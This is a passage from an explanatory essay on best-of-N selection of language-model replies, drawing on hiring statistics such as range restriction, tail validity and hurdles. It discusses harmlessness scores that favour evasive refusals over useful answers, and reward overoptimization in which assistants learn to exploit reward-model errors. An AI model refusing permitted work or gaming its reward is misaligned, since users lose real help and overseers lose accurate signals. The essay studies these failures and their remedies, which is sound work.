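For the top 5%, this is (0.45 − 0.216) / 0.784, or 0.30. The worse measure now looks better, as it does whenever the employer keeps fewer than about two thirds of the applicants. A developer who compared a harmlessness score with an unused relevance score only on the selected answers could make the same mistake and discard the better score.

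Best-of-N narrows the range of scores somewhat less than a fixed cut-off does. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the winners of repeated best-of-16 draws have a standard deviation of 0.54, compared with 0.38 for candidates above a cut-off that keeps the top sixteenth. A validity of 0.50 among all candidates would fall to 0.30 among the best-of-16 winners and to 0.22 above the cut-off.

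### What stays the same

Direct restriction lowers the correlation between score and quality but does not change the slope of the line that relates them. If one extra point of score goes with half a point of extra quality among all candidates, it does so among the winners too. In Dunbar and Linn's 5,000 simulated cases, keeping only the half with the higher test scores lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.40 but left the line unchanged. The slope stays the same only if the relation is a straight line over the whole range. The formula for the correlation also requires the scatter around the line to be equally wide everywhere.

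A low correlation among winners therefore doesn't show that a score has failed. If it had failed, the line would flatten or turn downwards among the highest scores, as it would in the cleaners example if evasive replies scored above careful ones. Because u is never negative, r′ always has the same sign as r. So if a score correlates positively with quality among all candidates but negatively among its own winners, range restriction alone can't explain the change, though chance might.

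Slopes are less trustworthy under indirect restriction. In another of Dunbar and Linn's simulations, the variable used for selection correlated 0.90 with the test, so it was almost the same measure. The test's correlation with performance still fell from 0.60 to 0.41, and this time the line also became flatter. Much the same happened when they kept the half with the better performance. A developer would face this problem if moderators had removed the worst answers before the check.

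Mendoza, Bard and colleagues (2004), in *Criterion-Related Validity in Multiple-Hurdle Designs*, extend the analysis to employers who select with one test and then another. After such selection, an equation that uses only one of the tests gives the wrong slope for predicting performance, but an equation that includes both gives the right one. A developer who discards irrelevant answers and then picks the most harmless of the rest should therefore predict quality from the relevance and harmlessness scores together.

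### How a combined score can create a trade-off

Selecting by a sum of scores can distort the relation between those scores much more severely. Imagine 100 candidates, of which half are harmless and half are relevant, independently of each other, so that each of the four combinations has 25 candidates. Suppose a program discards the 25 that are neither harmless nor relevant. Half of the 50 harmless candidates are relevant, but all 25 remaining harmful ones are, because the program discarded the irrelevant ones. Anyone who saw only the remaining 75 would conclude that harmlessness reduces relevance.

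Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, measured this effect in simulated data. Two tests, A and B, had a correlation of 0.50 among all applicants. The researchers selected half of the applicants by each of several rules and recomputed the correlation among those selected.

| Rule for keeping half | Correlation between A and B afterwards |
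|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.35 |
| A alone | 0.33 |
| 10A + B | 0.25 |
| 3A + B | 0.13 |
| A + B | 0.05 |

When A and B were unrelated to begin with, selection on A + B produced a correlation of −0.47. An applicant with a low score on A can get a high total only with a very high score on B, so the rule keeps many applicants who are strong on one test and weak on the other. Under the rule "A, then B", the researchers removed the bottom quarter on A and then the bottom third of the rest on B. A high score on B couldn't rescue anyone who had failed on A, so the correlation changed much less. (Whether a sum or a series of minimum scores selects better answers is a separate question.)

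The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. If A and B follow bell curves with equal spreads, selection on A + B narrows the spread of the sum but leaves the spread of the difference, A − B, unchanged. With u now standing for the narrowing of the sum, the correlation becomes

r′ = ((1 + r)u² − (1 − r)) / ((1 + r)u² + (1 − r)).

When the employer keeps the top half, u² is 0.364. Unrelated tests then have a correlation of −0.636 / 1.364 = −0.47 among those kept, as in the simulation. If best-of-16 picked winners by the sum of unrelated harmlessness and relevance scores, the correlation among the winners would be −0.54.

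The effect also appears in real admissions data. In Belgium, about 30% of applicants for medical and dental studies passed an exam scored by adding up several tests. Among the 1,787 who passed and enrolled, Sackett and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13 between science knowledge and cognitive ability. Correcting for selection on the total raised it to 0.46. The same correction changed the correlation between cognitive ability and later grades in science courses from −0.07 to 0.16. Without it, one might conclude that students with more cognitive ability earn slightly worse science grades.

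The difference is smaller across published studies of hiring. Sackett and colleagues compared two groups of studies that correlated ability scores with interview scores. The average correlation was 0.19 in the 40 studies where employers couldn't have selected people on the total of the two scores, and 0.13 in the 22 where they did or might have. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

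The same caution applies when a trade-off between harmlessness and relevance is measured only among selected outputs. Reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness, such as the one Ganguli and colleagues used to pick replies, combine the two objectives into one score, which can work much like a sum. If the more harmless of the selected replies are also the less relevant ones, the selection itself may have produced part of the pattern.

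Selection by harmlessness alone has the opposite effect, making the trade-off look milder than it is. Because this is direct restriction, a true correlation of −0.30 between harmlessness and relevance would weaken to −0.17 among best-of-16 winners. A developer therefore needs to know how the system chose the outputs before interpreting a trade-off among them.

Range restriction doesn't affect the main evidence that harmlessness scores favour refusals. Tanwar and Atanasova's reward models scored fixed pairs of a refusal and an answer, which hadn't already been selected by a combined score.

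### One reward model, three sets of replies

Bai and colleagues tested their final reward model on held-out comparisons from three stages of their project, and its accuracy fell as the replies improved. It matched the workers' choices on 74% of the pairs from the original assistant, 70% from best-of-N and 67% from later assistants trained with reinforcement learning. This decline could reflect range restriction, real failure or both.

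These figures mainly concern helpfulness. The original data were split almost evenly between helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The best-of-N data contained about 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and only 2,000 harmlessness comparisons, and the data from the later assistants contained no harmlessness comparisons. If the first test set had the same mixture as the original data, the larger share of helpfulness comparisons in the later data could account for part of the drop from 74% to 70%.

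Range restriction could explain the whole decline. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an accurate reward model is right 74% of the time when two scores are 1.05 points apart, 70% when they differ by 0.85 and 67% when they differ by 0.71. If the typical gap between two replies shrank by about a third, accuracy would fall from 74% to 67% even if the scores were as trustworthy as before. That is plausible, because selection or training had already removed many of the poor replies. The restriction was indirect, since earlier reward models had guided the selection and training.

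In a related result, accuracy falls if both replies must score above a threshold. Bai and colleagues mention similar scores as a possible reason, but they also suggest that good replies may be inherently harder to tell apart, and that the reward model had few very good replies to learn from. The last two would be real weaknesses, and new data could fix the lack of examples.

Comparing pairs with equal score gaps would help separate these explanations. If a one-point lead predicts the worker's choice as often among the best replies as among the others, the lower overall accuracy comes from smaller gaps. If it predicts the choice less often, the scores have become less reliable. Bai and colleagues report that their scores became less well calibrated at the high end, so range restriction is probably only part of the explanation.

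### The dispute over corrections

Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate a test's validity among all applicants from its validity among the people hired. In Dunbar and Linn's simulation of direct selection, the correction raised the estimated correlation from 0.40 to 0.58, close to the true value of 0.60. When selection was based on a third variable, the formula gave only 0.54.

Stricter selection makes the estimate much less certain. Suppose a researcher has data on 100 people, selection has cut the spread of their scores to a third of what it was, and the corrected correlation is 0.50. Its standard error is about 0.20, compared with 0.075 for an unselected group of the same size, so a rough 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9. The corrected correlation also tends to be too small if the regression line flattens at the extremes, and too large if the scatter around the line narrows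 there.

In 2022, Paul Sackett and three colleagues argued that personnel psychologists had for decades overcorrected for range restriction. Psychologists summarizing the research often took the degree of restriction from studies in which employers had used the test to hire people, then applied it to studies of existing employees, who had mostly been hired in other ways. Sackett's group left out such corrections, which is largely why they estimated the validity of general mental ability tests at 0.31, compared with 0.51 in an influential 1998 summary.

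Their argument depends on indirect selection usually narrowing a test's spread only a little. If a test correlates 0.50 with whatever the employer used to select people, and the employer hires the top 30%, the scores of those hired keep about 90% of their original spread. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) say in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* that the correlation must reach about 0.70 for the effect to be large, and that different selection methods seldom correlate above 0.50.

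In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) respond that such high correlations are not implausible and that hiring 30% or fewer of the applicants is not extreme. They conclude that Sackett's group substantially underestimated the restriction in studies of existing employees.

The corrected correlation can depend heavily on the choice of u. One older analysis of a large set of US government studies put u at 0.67, while Sackett and colleagues derive 0.86 from a later reanalysis of the same studies. For an observed correlation of 0.25, the direct formula gives a corrected correlation of 0.36 with the first value and 0.29 with the second.

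In their reply, Sackett and colleagues also cite a 1984 summary in which ability tests had an average validity of 0.34 in studies of existing employees, 0.30 in studies of applicants hired without the test, and 0.26 in studies of applicants hired with it. The validity was lowest in the studies where one would expect the most range restriction. Sackett and colleagues advise researchers to correct a validity if they know how widely scores varied before selection, and otherwise to leave it uncorrected and accept that it may be somewhat too low.

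Later evidence suggests that the corrections now matter less. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, examined 649 validity figures from four periods and found that corrections are now minimal in about 75% of cases. They attribute this to rising education, which has made the applicants for any one occupation more alike. The wider argument about ability tests has continued, and Oh co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* with Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025).

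Much of this dispute exists because researchers often don't know how widely the original applicants' scores varied. A developer who uses best-of-N can record the score of every candidate and calculate u directly. But the correction would still be unreliable if the line bends near the top, and the developer needs to find out whether it does.

### Keeping a sample of unselected candidates

It is better to collect data that need no correction. Dunbar and Linn say that researchers should ideally estimate a test's validity from a random sample of applicants. Similarly, Mendoza and colleagues say that if an employer hired at random, whether a performance rating was missing would be unrelated to the test results, so the missing ratings wouldn't bias the estimate.

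Few employers would hire at random for research, but the US Army Air Forces studied a less restricted group during the Second World War. *The Classification Program* (DuBois, 1947) tabulates the validity of the Army Air Forces' tests for an entire experimental group and, separately, for the members who had passed the qualifying examination.

A developer can do this much more easily than an employer because the rejected replies already exist. Judging them adds only the cost of the ratings, as long as users never see them. For a sample of prompts, an evaluator should keep the winning reply and a few candidates drawn at random from all N, along with their scores. Judges should then rate safety and relevance separately, without knowing which reply won.

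The evaluator needs at least two random candidates per prompt to check whether the higher-scoring one is also the better answer, because scores are comparable only within a prompt.

Only about 31 of 500 random candidates would score in the top sixteenth for their prompts, so the evaluator also needs the winners to study high-scoring answers. The evaluator can measure scores and quality relative to each prompt's average, fit a line to the random candidates, and check whether the winners lie on it. If they do, range restriction is enough to explain a low correlation among the winners. If the winners are worse than the line predicts, the score overstates the quality of the answers that best-of-N gives to users.

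## Does the score still track good answers at the top?

Tail validity is how well a score tracks quality among the highest-scoring answers. A score loses tail validity if its relation to quality changes near the top, so that quality stops rising with the score, starts to fall, or varies more from one answer to the next. Stronger selection then stops helping and may do harm. Range restriction, the narrower spread of scores among selected answers, is a separate effect. It lowers the correlation between score and quality even when the relation stays the same, so it only makes a good score look weak.

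A good answer here is both safe and responsive. A harmlessness score could therefore identify the safest replies without error and still track good answers poorly among its top-scoring replies, because the safest replies may not answer the question.

### A straight relation and a bent one

Suppose judges give each reply a single rating from 0 to 10 for how safe and responsive it is. Two reward models each score the replies −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, with equal numbers of replies at each score. At every score, the judges rate half of the replies two points above the average in the table and half two points below it.

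With the first reward model, quality rises steadily:

| Score | Average quality | Change from the score below |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | |
| −1 | 4 | +1 |
| 0 | 5 | +1 |
| 1 | 6 | +1 |
| 2 | 7 | +1 |

With the second, quality rises quickly, levels off and then falls:

| Score | Average quality | Change from the score below |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | |
| −1 | 4.5 | +2.5 |
| 0 | 6 | +1.5 |
| 1 | 6.5 | +0.5 |
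| 2 | 6 | −0.5 |

Across all replies, the two reward models look almost equally good. The correlation between score and quality is 0.58 for the first and 0.55 for the second, and the best-fitting straight line has the same slope for both. Among the highest-scoring replies, those that score 1 or 2, the first model's correlation drops to 0.24. This drop comes entirely from the narrower range of scores, since one more point of score still corresponds to one more point of quality. The second model's correlation falls to −0.12, and its replies that score 2 are worse on average than those that score 1.

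Tail validity can fall without changing the average rating. If the first model's scatter at the top score grew from two points to three, the winning answers would still average 7, but half of them would rate 4 instead of 5.

A developer needs many judged replies near the top of the score range to tell whether quality keeps rising with the score or starts to fall. With ten replies at each of the two highest scores, the standard error of the difference between their average quality is about 0.9 points, which is too large to reliably distinguish a rise of 1 from a fall of 0.5. With a hundred replies at each score, the standard error is under 0.3.

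Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, look for a bend before any selection takes place. They use texts that several people have rated and forecast how average quality will change as selection moves the output by d nats:

change in quality = A × √d + B × d.

A depends on how closely score and quality move together overall. B measures the bend, and a negative value means the gain is starting to level off. In the tables above, A is 2 for both reward models, while B is 0 for the first and −0.7 for the second. Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the texts in each set and tested the forecasts on the rest. Including B consistently reduced the error.

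The forecasts were checked only up to 0.10 nats, which is very gentle selection. By the usual formula, picking the better of two candidates moves the output by 0.19 nats. At 0.10 nats, the forecast gains for the two tables would be 0.63 and 0.56 points, so a serious bend can look minor at first. The method can signal a bend in the score, but it can't locate the point where quality starts to fall.

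### Evidence from hiring

Whether a hiring test still predicts performance among top scorers seems to depend on what it measures. Psychologists have long thought that job performance rises linearly with mental ability, and *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Le, Oh and colleagues, 2011) cites Coward and Sackett (1990) as part of the evidence. But the older studies weren't sensitive enough to detect a bend in the line among the very highest scores. *Ability-performance relationships in education and employment settings* (Arneson, Sackett and Beatty, 2011) therefore examined four large data sets.

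Their four data sets covered 170,286 people in total, according to a psychologist's summary of the work, NeoAcademic's *Gladwell Was Wrong* (2011). One data set linked US soldiers' test scores to ratings of their job performance, and the other three linked students' scores to their college grades. The researchers divided each range of scores into four segments and compared the slopes, because range restriction distorts slopes much less than it distorts correlations. Performance rose with ability throughout the range, and the slope was often steeper at the top than at the bottom.

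Le and colleagues found a different pattern for personality. They compared the questionnaire answers of 602 employees of a large public organisation with supervisors' ratings of their work. In simple jobs, such as typist or driver, performance peaked when conscientiousness was only 0.23 standard deviations above average. By the fitted curve, someone two standard deviations above average would perform about 0.4 standard deviations worse than someone at the peak. In complex jobs, such as engineer, performance peaked at 2.33 standard deviations above average, a level that few people reach. Le and colleagues suggest that very conscientious people can be too slow and cautious for simple jobs that require speed.

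The evidence for this bend is weak. Allowing for a curve explained only 1.4 percentage points more of the variation in task performance. In a second sample of 956 employees at 25 organisations, Le and colleagues found no curve for conscientiousness. For emotional stability, they found curves in voluntary helpfulness and harmful behaviour at work, but not in performance of the job's main tasks.

Other studies' findings also conflict. *Investigating Nonlinear Conscientiousness-Job Performance Relations for Clerical Employees* (2005) reports that the benefit of conscientiousness levelled off in two groups of about 200 clerical workers. The much larger *A large sample investigation of the presence of nonlinear personality-job performance relationships* (2018) examined 123 data sets from the same personality questionnaire and found minimal evidence of curved relationships. Declines in performance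 at high scores were very small on average, and job complexity made no difference.

A recent study by In-Sue Oh, who also worked on Le and colleagues' paper, falls in between. It covered 1,190 employees of a pharmaceutical company and is described in Temple University's *Revisiting the Nature and Strength of the Personality Job Performance Relations* (2026). Extremely high conscientiousness brought no further benefit, but the university reports that models that allowed for a curved relationship predicted performance only slightly better than linear ones.

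Ability tests thus seem to stay valid among top scorers, and personality tests probably lose little validity there. A harmlessness score may behave more like a measure of caution than of ability. Once a reply contains nothing dangerous, a higher score has to come from something else, such as softer wording or less detail, and these changes can eventually remove the answer. Selection among model replies can also be much stricter than in hiring. The reassuring result from the 123 data sets concerns realistic cut-offs for job applicants, while best-of-64 mostly picks from the top few per cent of a model's replies.

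### Rising and falling quality in language models

Bai and colleagues noticed early that their reward models became less reliable at high scores. To study this, they split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained assistants by reinforcement learning on one reward model's scores and checked the results with the other. The two models' scores were similar at first, but later the second model's were lower. The assistants had apparently learned to exploit errors that only the first model made, though larger reward models were more robust to this.

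This check can't detect errors that both reward models share, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. If the workers' choices favoured refusals in both halves of the data, both models would score refusals too highly, and their scores could agree no matter how evasive the assistant became.

Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human ratings by treating a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true judge of quality. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its comparisons. As selection by a smaller model's score became stronger, true quality rose and then fell. With d now standing for the *square root* of the distance in nats, the change under best-of-N followed

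change in quality = d × (α − β × d),

where α sets the initial rise and β the later loss. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then successfully tested it on up to 60,000. Training the smaller reward models on more comparisons reduced the decline. Using a larger language model to write the replies made little difference to when it began.

Under the formula, quality declines slowly after its peak. If it peaked at 16 candidates, 64 would still keep 90% of the gain, and the gain would disappear only at about 4,200. In the cleaners example, the share of careful answers falls much faster because evasive replies always score highest on that prompt. An average over many prompts could hide such a drop on a few of them. Gao and colleagues' method also treats the large reward model's scores as true quality, so if those scores were too high for refusals, their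 curves wouldn't show the loss.

For reinforcement learning, the formula uses β × log d instead of β × d. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this version also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality.

More recent experiments use questions with known answers, so researchers can measure quality without another reward model. Huang and colleagues tested several language models on GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems, and saw accuracy rise and eventually fall as the number of candidate answers grew. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block sampled up to 512 answers per problem from Llama 3.2 3B and used OASST, an existing reward model, to choose among them. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with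 512 candidates. Two newer reward models of similar size did worse than OASST and showed the same pattern.

These experiments show that reward model scores can stop tracking answer quality among the highest-scoring answers, even at values of N that are practical for developers. But the experiments test correct reasoning, so they don't measure how quickly a harmlessness score starts to favour evasive answers as N increases.

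### Common small errors and rare large ones

The effect of extreme selection depends partly on how often the score contains very large errors. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A reply can reach a score of 6 with a quality of 3 and an error of 3, or with an ordinary quality of 0 and an error of 6.

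If errors follow the same bell curve, they have thin tails, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare. The combination of 3 and 3 is then about 8,100 times as likely as the combination of 0 and 6, so a very high score is good evidence of quality. For thin-tailed errors of this kind, Gao and colleagues derive

average quality at a given score = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

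If quality and error have equal variances, replies that score 6 have an average quality of 3, and replies that score 10 have an average quality of 5. On average, half of any increase in score is error, but stronger selection always improves quality. Gao and colleagues reach nearly the same result when they assume that no error can exceed a small fixed size.

Heavy-tailed errors are usually small but occasionally enormous. In a standard example, the probability density of an error z is proportional to 1/(1 + z²/3)². A score of 6 is then about 8.5 times as likely to come from ordinary quality and an error of 6 as from a quality of 3 and an error of 3. Replies that score 10 have an average quality of about 0.4, and those that score 20 average about 0.2. As selection becomes more extreme, average quality returns towards that of a randomly drawn reply. Kwa and colleagues proved this result in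 general form.

Thin tails alone don't prevent evasive answers, though, because a harmlessness score's errors depend on whether a reply answers the question.

### Limiting the selection pressure

The simplest remedy is to sample fewer candidates. In the cleaners example the best number is three, but it varies between prompts. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, a program that uses replies whose scores and true quality are known to find the number of candidates beyond which quality falls. If quality falls from the start, the best number is one, which means no selection.

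HedgeTune relies on quality having at most one turning point, which isn't guaranteed. It also needs quality ratings that count evasive answers as bad. A developer with enough of these ratings could use them to train a better score.

Soft best-of-N can also weaken selection without changing N. It picks one of the N candidates at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is zero, every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

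Soft best-of-N has the advantage of taking the size of score differences into account. Suppose 16 candidates include five harmful replies that score −3, ten careful ones that score 0 and one evasive reply that scores 0.41. Ordinary best-of-16 always returns the evasive reply. With λ = 2, the soft version returns it 18% of the time and a harmful reply 0.1% of the time. With λ = 1, the figures are 13% and 2%. Soft selection works well here because the score gap between harmful and careful replies is much larger than the gap between careful and evasive ones. If the evasive reply scored 2 instead of 0.41, the soft version with λ = 2 would return it 85% of the time.

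Khalaf and colleagues also suggest drawing N at random for each prompt from a Poisson distribution. This comes very close to the theoretical optimum of reinforcement learning, and a single setting controls the selection pressure. The method still returns the highest-scoring candidate, so it doesn't remove a preference for refusals in the scoring.

Another approach penalises the selection rule for making rare replies much more common. Huang and colleagues developed such a rule and proved that, once N is large enough, increasing it further doesn't reduce the quality of the chosen replies. Sriraman and Block's rule penalises only the probability that a reply gains beyond a chosen multiple, M, of its original probability. They prove that Huang and colleagues' rule can be arbitrarily worse than theirs at winning comparisons.

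Suppose this penalty is strong enough to act as an absolute ceiling, with M = 1.5. In the cleaners example, the highest-scoring permitted mixture is a random draw from the top two thirds of replies. This removes all the harmful replies and raises the evasive share only from 5% to 7.5%. With M = 20, selecting on the score could make every answer evasive. A low ceiling works here because removing a minority of harmful replies takes much less selection than making a rare kind of reply dominant. A ceiling of 1.5 would help much less on a prompt that the model already evades half the time, since evasive replies could still reach 75%.

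The corresponding penalty in reinforcement learning may have little more effect than stopping training early. When Gao and colleagues penalised distance from the original model, true quality at any given distance was no better than without the penalty, although they caution that this could depend on their settings.

Le and colleagues suggest that employers filling simple jobs could reject applicants with very high personality scores as well as very low ones. This would also exclude some people who faked their answers. The same idea in best-of-N would discard the responses with the highest harmlessness scores. It would remove evasive replies about household cleaners, but if a user asked how to gas a neighbour, it could discard the refusal and keep a harmful answer.

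All these rules still depend on the score. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any selection method, there are cases where it falls short of a better model by at least

¼ × √(C × average squared error of the score).

C measures how much more often the better model gives its replies than the original model does. If C is 16 and the average squared error is 0.04, the shortfall is at least 0.2 on a quality scale from 0 to 1.

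### Penalties for unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues reason that a reward model is most likely to be wrong about replies unlike those it was trained on, so they subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from each score. The first layers of the reward model turn a prompt and reply into a list of numbers. A second, smaller network learns to predict these numbers, using typical replies from the language model. Its predictions are worse for unusual replies, and the size of its error determines the penalty.

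They trained the second network only on GSM8K but also tested it on MATH-500, a harder set of math problems, and BigBench-Hard, a set of other reasoning tasks. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
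| Smallest penalty only | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the loss on GSM8K and about half of it on BigBench-Hard. Selecting the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model's score worked best on the two sets that the second network hadn't trained on. On these tasks, at least, typical answers were correct more often than high-scoring ones.

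The penalty works to the extent that bad answers are unusual, but canned refusals are often very familiar text. If the second network were trained on a chat model's ordinary replies, which repeat the same stock refusals many times, it could probably predict those refusals well. Careful answers vary more in content and wording, so they might receive larger penalties, which would widen the refusal's lead. Yu and colleagues tested only reasoning tasks, so their results don't show how large this effect would be.

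The penalty for unfamiliarity is more promising against some other evasive answers. Incoherent text should be hard to predict. Small talk about the weekend is ordinary text but an unusual reply to a question about household cleaners, and the second network processes the prompt and reply together. The penalty might therefore reduce off-topic answers but leave refusals as common as before or make them more common.

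The penalty is meant to correct the reward model's mistakes on unfamiliar replies, but a refusal's high score may be an accurate measure of harmlessness. A refusal to discuss household cleaners, for example, contains nothing harmful, so there is no error to correct. The refusal is overrated only if quality includes answering the question, which the harmlessness score was never meant to measure.

A developer could leave refusals out of the second network's training data, so they would count as unfamiliar. The penalty would then make evasive refusals less likely to be selected, but it would also apply to justified ones.

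## Combined scores and hurdles, and relevance as a hurdle

A harmlessness score doesn't measure relevance, so a developer who wants answers that are both safe and responsive needs a second score and a rule for using the two together. Personnel psychologists have long compared two kinds of rule. Compensatory scoring adds the scores, often with weights, so a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another. A hurdle is a minimum score on one quality that a candidate must reach regardless of its other scores.

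The two rules can lead to different choices from the same candidates. Suppose the question about household cleaners has two possible replies, small talk about the weekend and a careful answer, each with scores from 0 to 1.

| Reply | Harmlessness | Relevance | Sum with equal weights | Sum with harmlessness × 4 | Relevance of at least 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | No |
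| Careful answer | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 3.7 | Yes |

With equal weights, the careful answer scores higher. If harmlessness counts more than three times as much as relevance, the perfectly harmless small talk scores higher. A hurdle on relevance excludes the small talk whatever the weights. A weighted sum can therefore work only while the weight on harmlessness stays moderate, and a developer who has just seen a harmful answer get through will want to raise that weight.

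### What employers gain by adding scores

Research on hiring mostly favours combined scores. *The Utility of Personnel Selection Decisions* (Ock and Oswald, 2018) simulated employers who used either combined scores or hurdles. Those who used combined scores hired applicants with higher expected job performance and, in most conditions, got a higher return after costs. Hurdles save money because only applicants who pass the cheap tests take the expensive ones.

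personnelSelectionUtility's *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation*, part of the documentation for a statistics package, shows in an example how close the two rules can be. An employer has 500 applicants for 100 posts and four measures: mental ability, conscientiousness, life history and a structured interview. Under the combined rule, every applicant completes all four, and the employer hires the top 20% by total score. Under the hurdle rule, the employer adds up the scores on the three cheap measures, interviews only the top 25% (125 people) and hires 80% of them.

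| | Combined score | Hurdles |
|---|---|---|
| Expected performance of those hired, in standard deviations above average | 0.586 | 0.570 |
| Cost of testing | $500,000 | $162,500 |
| Net value, if one standard deviation of performance is worth $60,000 | $3.02 million | $3.26 million |

The performance gap may be sampling error. The package calculates the combined rule's figure with a formula but estimates the hurdle rule's figure from only 1,000 simulated applicants who passed. An average over 1,000 people has a standard error of about 0.03, nearly twice the gap. The hurdle rule in this example is also mild, since its first stage is itself a sum and the interview rejects only one person in five.

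Requiring applicants to pass four separate hurdles leads to lower expected performance than selecting them on a combined score. In personnelSelectionUtility's *Reproducing canonical examples from the literature*, expected performance was 0.838 with the combined score and 0.599 with the hurdles. But the combined score kept 20% of applicants, while the hurdles kept 27%. If the combined score had also kept 27%, expected performance would have been about 0.73, so nearly half of the gap comes from the difference in strictness and the rest from the hurdles themselves.

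### Why hurdles reject good applicants

Every test has some random error, and near a cut-off that error decides who passes. Suppose the errors on three tests each have a standard deviation of 0.5, and an applicant's true ability is 0.2 above the cut-off on all three. The applicant fails each test 34% of the time, and at least one of the three 72% of the time. If the employer instead compares the total score with the sum of the three cut-offs, the applicant fails only 24% of the time, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

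Hurdles also discard information. An applicant who narrowly misses a cutoff gets the same result as one who misses it by a wide margin, and an outstanding score counts no more than a bare pass. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* (2017) shows that, in some settings, adding a second test as a hurdle can bring no benefit or even make selection less valid than using the first test alone.

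Real exams have the same problem. In *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015) studied 147 medical students in Heidelberg who had to pass two written exams and a practical one. Each exam was fairly reliable, at over 0.75 out of 1, but the overall pass/fail decision agreed only moderately with whether students truly met the minimum (0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). One reason is that very few students failed, which makes failures hard to identify reliably.

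The students could also retake each exam twice. Möltner and colleagues estimate that only about half of those below the minimum would then fail overall, assuming nobody learned anything between attempts. Sampling replies from a language model until one passes a check likewise makes it more likely that a poor reply gets through.

### When one quality can't replace another

The package's simulations assume that job performance rises in a straight line with each test score. Under that assumption, a sum with the right weights is the best possible predictor, so the only advantage hurdles can have is lower cost. Also under that assumption, a high score on a mental ability test can make up for a weak interview.

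Other jobs require a minimum level in each of several skills. A doctor who knows all the theory but can't examine a patient can't do the job, and Möltner and colleagues consider separate minimums often justified when exams cover theory and practice. In *Comparison of optimal cutoff points for single and multiple tests in personnel selection*, Ben-Yashar, Nitzan and Vos (2006) likewise associate hurdles with such jobs, where strength in one skill doesn't usually make up for weakness in another. They also argue that an employer should set the cutoffs for all the tests together. Their equations imply that when a single failure means rejection, each cutoff should be lower than it would be if that test were used alone.

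A good answer to a sensitive question must be both relevant and harmless, and more of one quality doesn't make up for too little of the other. Small talk doesn't tell a user which cleaners to keep apart, however harmless it is, and adding detail to instructions for gassing a neighbour doesn't make them acceptable. This is the main reason to use a hurdle in best-of-N. Saving money matters much less, because the developer has already paid to generate all N candidates, and checking one usually takes far less computation than writing it.

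More relevance is still better once a reply is relevant enough to be useful, but a hurdle treats all replies that pass it the same. This limits what a hurdle should be used for. Many systems therefore use a hurdle for one quality and rank the replies that pass by another.

### LaMDA: a safety hurdle, then a sum

Google's LaMDA, a chat model that predates ChatGPT, combined both kinds of rule. As Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) describe in *LaMDA*, the model generated several candidate replies and estimated how safe each one was. It dropped those below a safety threshold, then ranked the rest by

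3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting),

where each P is the model's estimate of the probability that human raters would apply the label. Because the same model wrote and judged the replies, each judgement required processing only a few extra tokens.

Safety above the threshold gave a candidate no further advantage, so a canned refusal could not win by being the safest. The other labels were partly meant to discourage such replies. Thoppilan and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70% on sensibleness, higher than some large chat models. Such replies would score low on specificity.

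The ranking still lets a high score on one measure make up for low scores on the others. Suppose "I can't discuss that" scores 0.9 for sensible, 0.1 for specific and 0 for interesting. Its total is 2.8, because the sensible score counts three times. A careful answer with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 beats it with 4.0. But if the model gives the careful answer only 0.5 for sensible, along with 0.9 for specific and 0.3 for interesting, the total is 2.7 and the stock reply wins.

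The human labels behind these scores also contained hurdles. If a rater didn't mark a reply as sensible, it automatically counted as neither specific nor interesting. Thoppilan and colleagues report large gains in both safety and quality, but they didn't compare the safety threshold with adding safety to the sum, so their results don't show that the threshold caused the gains.

### Llama 2: switching between two scores

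In reinforcement learning for Llama 2, Meta rewarded each reply with either its safety score or its helpfulness score:

- the safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to provoke unsafe replies, or if the reply's safety score was below 0.15;
- the helpfulness score in all other cases.

On an untagged prompt, this works roughly like LaMDA's rule, with a minimum safety score followed by a ranking on helpfulness. The minimum of 0.15 was lenient, catching only 55% of the unsafe replies in Meta's test data. Of the replies that scored below it, 89% were unsafe.

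It also wasn't a strict hurdle, because a reply below the threshold kept its safety score as its reward. A harmless but useless reply with a helpfulness score of 0.05 would get a lower reward than an unsafe reply with a safety score of 0.10.

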